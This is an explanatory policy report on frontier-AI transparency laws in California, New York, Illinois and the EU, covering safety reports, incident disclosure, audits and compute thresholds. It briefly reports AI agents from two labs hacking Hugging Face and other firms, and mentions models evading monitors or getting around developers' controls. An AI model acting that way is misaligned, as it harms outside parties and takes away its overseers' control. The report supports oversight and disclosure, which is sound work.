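# Transparency requirements for frontier AI development: model testing, safety reports, incident disclosure and third-party audits

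## What development-stage transparency is and what it is for

Transparency requirements for frontier AI oblige developers to disclose how they test their models, what dangers they find, what goes wrong and what outside auditors conclude. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can afford to build one. California, New York and Illinois enacted such requirements in 2025 and 2026. The European Union has comparable rules, and many developers have voluntarily promised much of the same disclosure.

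The state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include an attack with a biological weapon and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Privacy notices and labels on AI-generated pictures mostly fall under other laws.

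A developer learns a lot about a model before anyone outside the company can use it, and some models are never released. Much of the argument over these laws has been about who else should have that knowledge, and how much of it.

### From training to release

Development begins with training, in which the developer's computers process huge amounts of text, code and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves. During training, the developer already knows how much computing power it has used and plans to use, and how well it is protecting the weights from theft. It can also save and test unfinished versions, so it knows roughly how capable the model is becoming. These test results are provisional, because a model that fails at a task may succeed after a few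 more weeks of training.

The company's staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test whether the model can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. This produces scores and a judgement about whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said in advance that it will add safeguards. Less visible facts about the testing include how long the testers had and which version of the model they tested.

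Many companies then use the model internally, often for software and AI research. From this they learn things that no test can show, such as what permissions staff gave the model, what it did when nobody was watching closely, and whether it ever got around the company's controls. After release, they also learn things that only large numbers of outside users can bring to light, such as misuses nobody at the company had thought of.

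In practice, the stages overlap. Staff may use a model while colleagues are still testing it, and a developer may retrain a model it has already released. The state laws use deployment as the dividing line. Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use the model, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving the model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count, according to the archived statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An outside laboratory can therefore test a model for months before the developer has to publish a report on it. But a launch to a few selected customers seems to count as deployment, since the definition sets no minimum number of users.

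### Two kinds of transparency

Deployment transparency is disclosure to users, customers and the public about a model they can already get. Like a label or a manual, it helps people choose a product and use it safely. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses.

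Development-stage transparency is disclosure about a model that the developer is still training or testing, or is using only in its own work. Most users have little need for it, but it helps governments and outside experts in two ways. First, it gives them early warning of abilities that they will have to prepare for and that rival developers may soon reach. Second, it lets them check the developer's decisions to continue training, give its own staff access to the model, or treat the safeguards as good enough. Otherwise, the company makes these decisions alone and under commercial pressure, and outsiders who see only the finished product cannot tell whether the decisions were reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

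California's legislators gave similar reasons in the findings that open SB 53. They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They also said that the authorities needed to hear of incidents promptly to respond to new and dangerous capabilities. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, adds a longer-term purpose. It presents disclosure as a way to build the evidence that future regulation will need, without restricting the models in the meantime.

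The transparency report required by SB 53 combines the two kinds of transparency. A large frontier developer, one with over $500 million in revenue the year before, must also use the report to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The public therefore reads at release what the company established during development. Partly for this reason, Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from a policy group, describes the law as focused on "deployment-stage obligations". That description fits the transparency report but understates the law's other requirements. Large developers must also publish how they manage the risks of internal use, and must send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, by default every three months, whether or not they ever release the model. However, SB 53 does not require a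 company to disclose a particular test result during training.

### One finding, disclosed at three moments

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is very good at hacking. The model can find previously unknown flaws in common software and write programs to exploit them. How useful this discovery is to other people depends on when they learn of it.

If the company discloses the test result during training, the most useful recipient is a government body that can run its own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, another Washington think tank. The center's staff could repeat the test on the unfinished model, and security agencies could warn software makers, who would then have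 the most time to repair their products. The developer could still change the training, stop it, or guard the weights more heavily before there is a finished model to steal. Public disclosure at this point would be a poor idea, because ordinary readers could do nothing with the news, thieves would learn which weights to target, and further training might change the result. None of the three state laws requires the company to disclose such a result at this stage.

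During internal use, employees run the model on the company's own systems, and it might break into a computer system by itself. If the developer has assessed this as a catastrophic risk, it sends a summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services, perhaps three months later. Officials there can ask questions and make preparations, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop the company from using the model. It is also unclear whether they may pass the warning on, because the law expressly allows the office to forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government but does not list summaries on internal use. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the responsible state office send such summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, so a federal cybersecurity agency might learn of the finding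 from New York rather than California.

Once a model is released, businesses can limit what it may access on their networks, security teams can use it to test their own software, independent researchers can try to reproduce the finding, and wary customers can buy something else. But SB 53 allows a developer to publish its report on the same day as the model, in which case attackers get the model the same day defenders read the warning. By then, the developer has already decided to release the model, a decision that earlier disclosure might have changed.

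In April 2026, in a case somewhere between internal use and release, Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human guidance. According to CSIS, this led the White House to explore government review of the most capable models before release, for the first time under the Trump administration. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar people without US citizenship from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Any time defenders gained came from Anthropic's choice to limit the release, and no state law obliged the company to warn the public sooner.

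Internal work can also do direct damage outside the company. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Knowing about this episode would not have helped users reading a product sheet at release, but the hacked firms had good reason to want to know what was going on inside the two companies.

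### Four instruments and three audiences

Disclosure rules rely on four instruments. *Test results* record what a model could do under stated conditions, and another laboratory with access can try to repeat them. *Safety reports* are the developer's account of what the results mean and what it does about them. They include the safety framework, which sets out the developer's standing procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the transparency report it publishes with each new model. They also include the risk report, in which the developer makes its case for how dangerous its models are as a group, including those it uses only internally. *Incident reports* are notices to the authorities that something has gone wrong. In an *audit*, an outsider with access to non-public information checks whether the company's claims and practices meet a stated standard.

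Model testing, safety reports, incident disclosure and third-party audits each make up for a weakness in the others. A company can write a reassuring safety report by emphasising its favourable tests, but a reader with the full results would notice. Incident reports reveal some of the problems that tests miss. Only someone with access to the company's internal records, such as an auditor, can check whether it reported all its incidents.

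The state laws deliberately give the public, the regulator and the auditor different information. The public gets the safety framework and the transparency report, from which the developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The regulator gets incident reports and the summaries on internal use. California and New York exempt these from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The public later gets only an annual digest of incidents with the names removed.

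Private auditors see more of a developer's information than the public or the state does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, take no notes and keep it confidential. The public receives a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see too.

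Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors, or of the flaws it found in widely used software, would help attackers more than voters. Facts about unreleased models are also commercially valuable, and a company may write more frankly if only a small office will read its report than if its competitors can read it too.

Political opposition also limited what SB 53 makes public. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to publish risk assessments for the models they use internally. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) described this at the time as "something no major developer currently does". By September, legislators had replaced publication with confidential summaries. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing that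 month, lists this among the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, nobody outside the office that receives the summaries can tell whether they were thorough or whether anyone acted on them.

### How the rules came about

The first influential measure was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers above a set level of computing power to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. This made it a development-stage measure in the strict sense. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but most of the state bills kept its use of computing power to identify frontier models. In May 2024, 20 companies made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess and reduce severe risks and publish a safety framework. The companies have kept them unevenly. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic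 a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

California had meanwhile considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, it was the first state or national bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable for critical harms that their models caused or materially enabled, required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and made cloud providers monitor what their customers were developing. As Future of Privacy Forum explains, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the shutdown capability in place before the initial training run. The bill would also have required annual outside audits. Opponents called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a threat to open-source development, and predicted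 that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report treated transparency as the key to progress on safety and favoured third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Within weeks, Senator Scott Wiener had expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report's "trust, but verify" approach, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

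Legislators then narrowed the bill again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. That last change is probably one reason the OpenAI hack fell outside the law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

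New York's law was initially stricter than California's but was amended to be close to it. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original article, removing the bar on release and adopting several of California's definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that other provisions still differ markedly from California's, and that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write detailed rules.

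Illinois revived the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315 is the third such state law and the first to require an audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. It is less certain whether the laws will last. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in mid-2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, but a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, and the administration wants Congress to override them.

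The European Union imposes similar requirements through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties only broadly, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains them in more detail. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. CSIS attributes the resemblance to the American laws largely to the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California Report.

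The agent hacks are the first enforcement test of the European rules (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. In early December the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions. Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

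| Regime | Dates | Regulator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (receives reports); Attorney General (enforces) | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General (enforces) | Enacted, not yet in force |
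| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General (enforces) | Enacted, not yet in force |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force from 1 August 2024; Code published July 2025; enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | In force; Commission assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic |

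## Working out which developers and models are covered

Whether a developer must make any of these disclosures depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations went into training its model. In the American states, the developer's revenue then determines how many duties it has. Where the developer operates and a few exemptions affect coverage less often.

### Counting the training compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The law therefore does not cover a system built only to forecast the weather, however much computing power its training took. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that became the final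 RAISE Act, has the same definition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's act.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that figure. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, and stricter duties apply. A much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, helps to identify general-purpose models. Their developers mainly have to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

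A developer can estimate its figure before training starts. For most language models the usual approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter when the model reads a token and four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its July guidelines on general-purpose models, for "dense" models in which every parameter works on every token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and for these the total parameter count would give too high an answer, so N should include only the active part.

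For a model with a trillion active parameters (N = 10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (D = 2 × 10^13), C is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the thresholds in all three states and the EU. For a smaller model with N = 3 × 10^11 and D = 1.5 × 10^13, C is 2.7 × 10^25. The EU's systemic-risk rules apply to this model, but a developer with no larger model has no obligations under the three state laws.

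The developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a share of 50%. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 25,000 chips about three months.

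Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, provided the developer documents its assumptions. The state laws don't prescribe a method or allow a margin of error. With an error of up to 30%, the true figure in the trillion-parameter example could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, so a developer that close to the state threshold would be wise to assume it has crossed it.

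The state definitions count the operations used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as well as those in the original training run. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the state threshold of 10^26, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning. The 6ND formula is a poor guide to compute at this stage, because the model generates many attempts that contribute little or nothing to the updates. Chip-hours are probably more reliable.

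The Commission gives more detail than the states about which computing power to count. A developer must include what it used to generate synthetic training data, even data it discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. Using this list for the California calculation is a reasonable guess, but SB 53 does not adopt the list.

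### Notifying the European Commission

In the EU, a company should estimate the total computing power used for training before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its use of computing power, in case later training takes the model over.

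The developer may argue in its notice that the model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are no defence, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model poses systemic risk even when well guarded. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. No official in the three states has a comparable power to designate models.

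### Revenue, place and exemptions

Under the state laws, a company that passes the compute test is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, those it controls, and those under the same control. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if it belongs to a conglomerate with $10 billion. The revenue of an outside investor with a minority stake and no control is not counted. The definition does not limit revenue to AI products or to sales in the state. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027.

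Under SB 53, a developer's revenue affects how many duties it has, but not whether its model is a frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, so CSIS is imprecise when it describes the law as covering only models from developers above the revenue threshold. The EU's test for systemic risk does not depend on revenue.

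The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the law may therefore reach developers outside California. Illinois ties its registration requirement to activity in the state but has no general clause like New York's. These differences hardly matter for a chatbot sold nationwide, but SB 53 might cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, while the RAISE Act would not.

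The EU rules apply if a company places the model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. A developer can avoid them by clearly excluding the Union from the model's distribution and use. If a customer builds the model into a product for the Union market anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the responsible provider.

The laws exempt few developers or models. New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. California has no academic exemption. None of the three states exempts models whose weights anyone can download. The EU excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's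 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Hard cases

*Fine-tuning another firm's model.* A start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^23 of its own to make it better at chemistry. The result is arguably a frontier model, because the state definitions count the original training run. The start-up may still not be a frontier developer. California and New York define the developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the start-up's own contribution counts. Illinois leaves those words out, so it is less clear that the start-up falls outside its definition.

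Under the Commission's rule, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here means 4 × 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is twelve times lower, so the start-up has good reason to ask the original developer for the figure. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

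*Distilled models.* In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters trains on 10^13 tokens written by a trillion-parameter teacher. The student's own training takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, but the teacher used about two operations per parameter per token to write the text, or 2 × 10^25 in all. If the text is not publicly accessible, the Commission's rule counts those operations toward the student's total, which puts the student over the EU threshold. The rule does not count the computation used to train the teacher. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data, and on the more natural reading the student stays far below 10^26. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models, set at $5 million in computing costs. CSIS links that tier to the alarm over the Chinese model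 DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that legislators dropped it because it would miss small, powerful models produced by other techniques.

*Families of models.* Developers often sell a large model alongside cheaper versions. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so cheaper versions developed from that run have the same status as the large one. Under the state laws, each version seems to need its own count of computing power. That count includes the computing power used to train the large model if the developer made the version by altering that model, but not if it trained the version from scratch.

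*A developer that has only begun training.* In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier model uses the past tense ("was trained"), so during a company's first such run there may be no frontier model yet for its framework or incident reports to cover. A court might well read the two definitions together to close this gap, since the words about starting a run would otherwise have very little effect. The gap is wider in Illinois, where the definition does not mention intention. The gap makes no practical difference to a company that already has a frontier model.

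European law is clearer about timing, because the Commission dates a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company has some basis for arguing that the rules do not cover a model it never intends to sell.

### What triggers each duty

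Once a developer knows its status, it needs to work out which events create which duties. The first five rows of the table describe SB 53, and New York and Illinois have close equivalents.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Having that status, with or without a release (from 2028 in Illinois) |
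| Summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | Discovering a critical safety incident involving a frontier model, released or not |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Making the statement |
| Registration (New York and Illinois only) | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
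| Independent audit (Illinois only) | Large frontier developers | Having that status on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first gaining it if later |
| Notice to the European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models for the EU market | Passing 10^25 operations, or learning that the model will |

A large developer could therefore use a frontier model for its own research for years without publishing a transparency report about it, though its other duties would still apply.

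SB 53 ties the transparency report to deployment, so a company that wants to delay the report has an incentive to read "deploy" narrowly. Deploying a model means making it available to a "third party", a term the law does not define. Employees are clearly not third parties. A sister company might be one, since the law groups affiliates with the developer only to add up revenue. Selling access over the internet counts as deployment because it is a form of use, and publishing the weights also counts.

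A company that sells an unreleased model's output, such as drug designs, may owe no transparency report in California, because it does not obviously make the model itself available to its customers. The EU rules might well apply to the same company, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

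The exception for sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation clearly covers an outside testing laboratory. It is less clear whether it covers a preview for selected customers who use the model in their ordinary work and report its faults. If they pay for the model and rely on it, evaluation is probably not the primary purpose. Illinois law adds "researching" to the exception, which makes it easier to let university scientists study an unreleased model.

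It can also be unclear when an updated model needs a new transparency report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so each company partly sets its own threshold.

### Compute, capability or company size

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, gives three reasons why compute thresholds are popular. There are fairly authoritative ways to measure training compute, developers can estimate it in advance, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But the report advises against using training compute alone, because efficiency gains can quickly make a threshold obsolete and compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. If governments use such thresholds at all, the report favours using them as a cheap first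 filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

Events since then have strengthened the case against relying on compute alone. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet was not judged much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Developers also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which does not add to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might give a model trained with 10^24 operations an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model of diminishing returns to argue that small systems will gradually close the gap with large ones. If so, fixed compute thresholds will miss a growing share of important models.

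Compute thresholds may also cover many models that are not at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) by the end of 2028, and some of them will be well behind the leading models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would match the American laws but exclude most of the models the EU threshold now covers.

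Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models that is. As of May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. This is almost certainly an undercount. The three models all date from 2025, and Mythos, whose hacking ability worried the White House, is not among them. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Data on AI Models* that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. It has published a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be above or below the state threshold.

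The state laws do little to fill this gap because they don't require transparency reports to include training compute. The European Commission receives the figure, but the public does not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the numbers developers report. From 2027, New York and Illinois will at least publish lists of registered large frontier developers, so outsiders can see which companies consider themselves covered and ask about any that are missing.

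A capability-based test would determine coverage by what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes to cover general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would keep up with the field and cover small models that perform like large ones. Its main drawback is that developers cannot be sure of a model's abilities until they have trained and tested it, by which time the early duties should already apply. A relative test also stops covering models as the leaders advance, even though a model that can help build a weapon is no less dangerous because a better one exists.

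A third approach is to regulate companies according to their size or spending. This would cover experiments and internal work without a separate calculation for each model, and a company could not avoid regulation by keeping every model just below a threshold. Outsiders can already make rough estimates for whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for the computing capacity of five leading developers. But a rich company may have only harmless models, and the California Report describes general thresholds of this kind as undesirable for now. A pending Michigan bill combines company and model thresholds. It would apply to developers that spent over $100 million on computing for their models in the past year, and to models that cost over $5 million each.

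The EU's combination of a compute threshold, a right of rebuttal and a power to designate smaller models seems the best of the existing designs. Developers can tell early and fairly clearly whether they are covered, and officials can correct the result when compute is a poor guide to risk. But companies below the threshold face some uncertainty, and the design works only if the Commission has enough staff and information to notice a small but dangerous model.

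California relies on yearly review instead. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider comparable federal and international thresholds and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. It must also consider how early and how easily a company can tell that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute thresholds meet those last criteria better than capability thresholds do, so a wholesale change of approach seems unlikely. Any new definition will need another act of the legislature, because the department can only make recommendations. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and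 require further legislation.

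## Writing a safety framework and keeping to it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Each company decides the substance of its own framework and is legally accountable for following it.

### The ten matters

California law requires a framework to cover ten matters. The table groups them by subject and gives an example of each from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its obligations in California and the EU.

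| Subject | What the developer must describe | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses levels of ability that could pose a catastrophic risk | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control |
| Safeguards | How it applies mitigations in light of those assessments | Measures to suit the model and its deployment, "as appropriate" |
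| Decisions | How it reviews risks and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Decisions | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts |
| Decisions | How it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | The procedures cover internally deployed models "in some cases" |
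| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights | Encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person |
| Security | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | A response plan with steps for triage, investigation and reporting |
| Governance | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Draws on ISO 42001 and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency |
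| Governance | How it updates the framework and decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report | A review at least every 12 months and after relevant changes in law, technology or practice |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry all this out | Legal and compliance reviews, with board oversight of material changes |

The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter but sets no minimum level of safety. It does not specify how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, what security a developer must have, or when a developer must bring in an outside evaluator. OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" expert input probably satisfies the law, although it commits OpenAI to nothing. A framework must address all ten matters to be lawful, but it need not address them thoroughly.

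The duty to comply can therefore be stricter for the more careful company. Suppose a developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for two weeks, then cuts one test to nine days to meet a launch date. The developer has broken the law, although a rival that promised only to consider outside testing could legally do none.

Two other duties help outsiders compare a company's conduct with its framework. In the transparency report for each new model, a large developer must summarize the steps it took to fulfil the framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law excuses such statements if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances, but its text contains no equivalent defence for a developer that fails to follow its framework after honestly misreading it.

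### The European version

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write a Safety and Security Framework that addresses four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier will need. They must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives the full document, while the public may see only a summary.

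OpenAI's framework serves both regimes, and parts of it go beyond what California requires. It covers manipulation, which is not among the kinds of incident in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, though OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets no detailed tiers. The company also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. It says it will draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has departed from the Code, but makes no such promise about SB 53.

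Even under the Code, the company decides where to set the tiers and how much risk to accept, so two signatories could lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### What makes a promise checkable

The highest cyberattack tier in OpenAI's framework is more specific than many such thresholds. A model reaches it if, with no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many" well-defended systems on which society depends. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the tier if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

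A company that wanted more freedom might have written:

> If a model shows severe cyber capabilities, we may consider further safeguards as appropriate.

Nobody could ever prove that a company had broken this promise. A checkable version might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> Before staff use a new model in their work, an outside laboratory will give it standard hacking tools and 100 hours on each of 20 fully patched systems from a published list. The model reaches this tier if, without human help, it takes full control of at least three systems through flaws unknown to their makers. If it does, we will stop training it the same day. Training may resume only after the laboratory confirms in writing that every safeguard in Annex A works. We will publish the result and our decision within 30 days.

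An auditor with the laboratory's records could tell whether the company had kept this promise. It uses "three of 20" instead of "many", and "full control" instead of "all severity levels". It also specifies who runs the test and when, what happens after a bad result, and who can end the pause.

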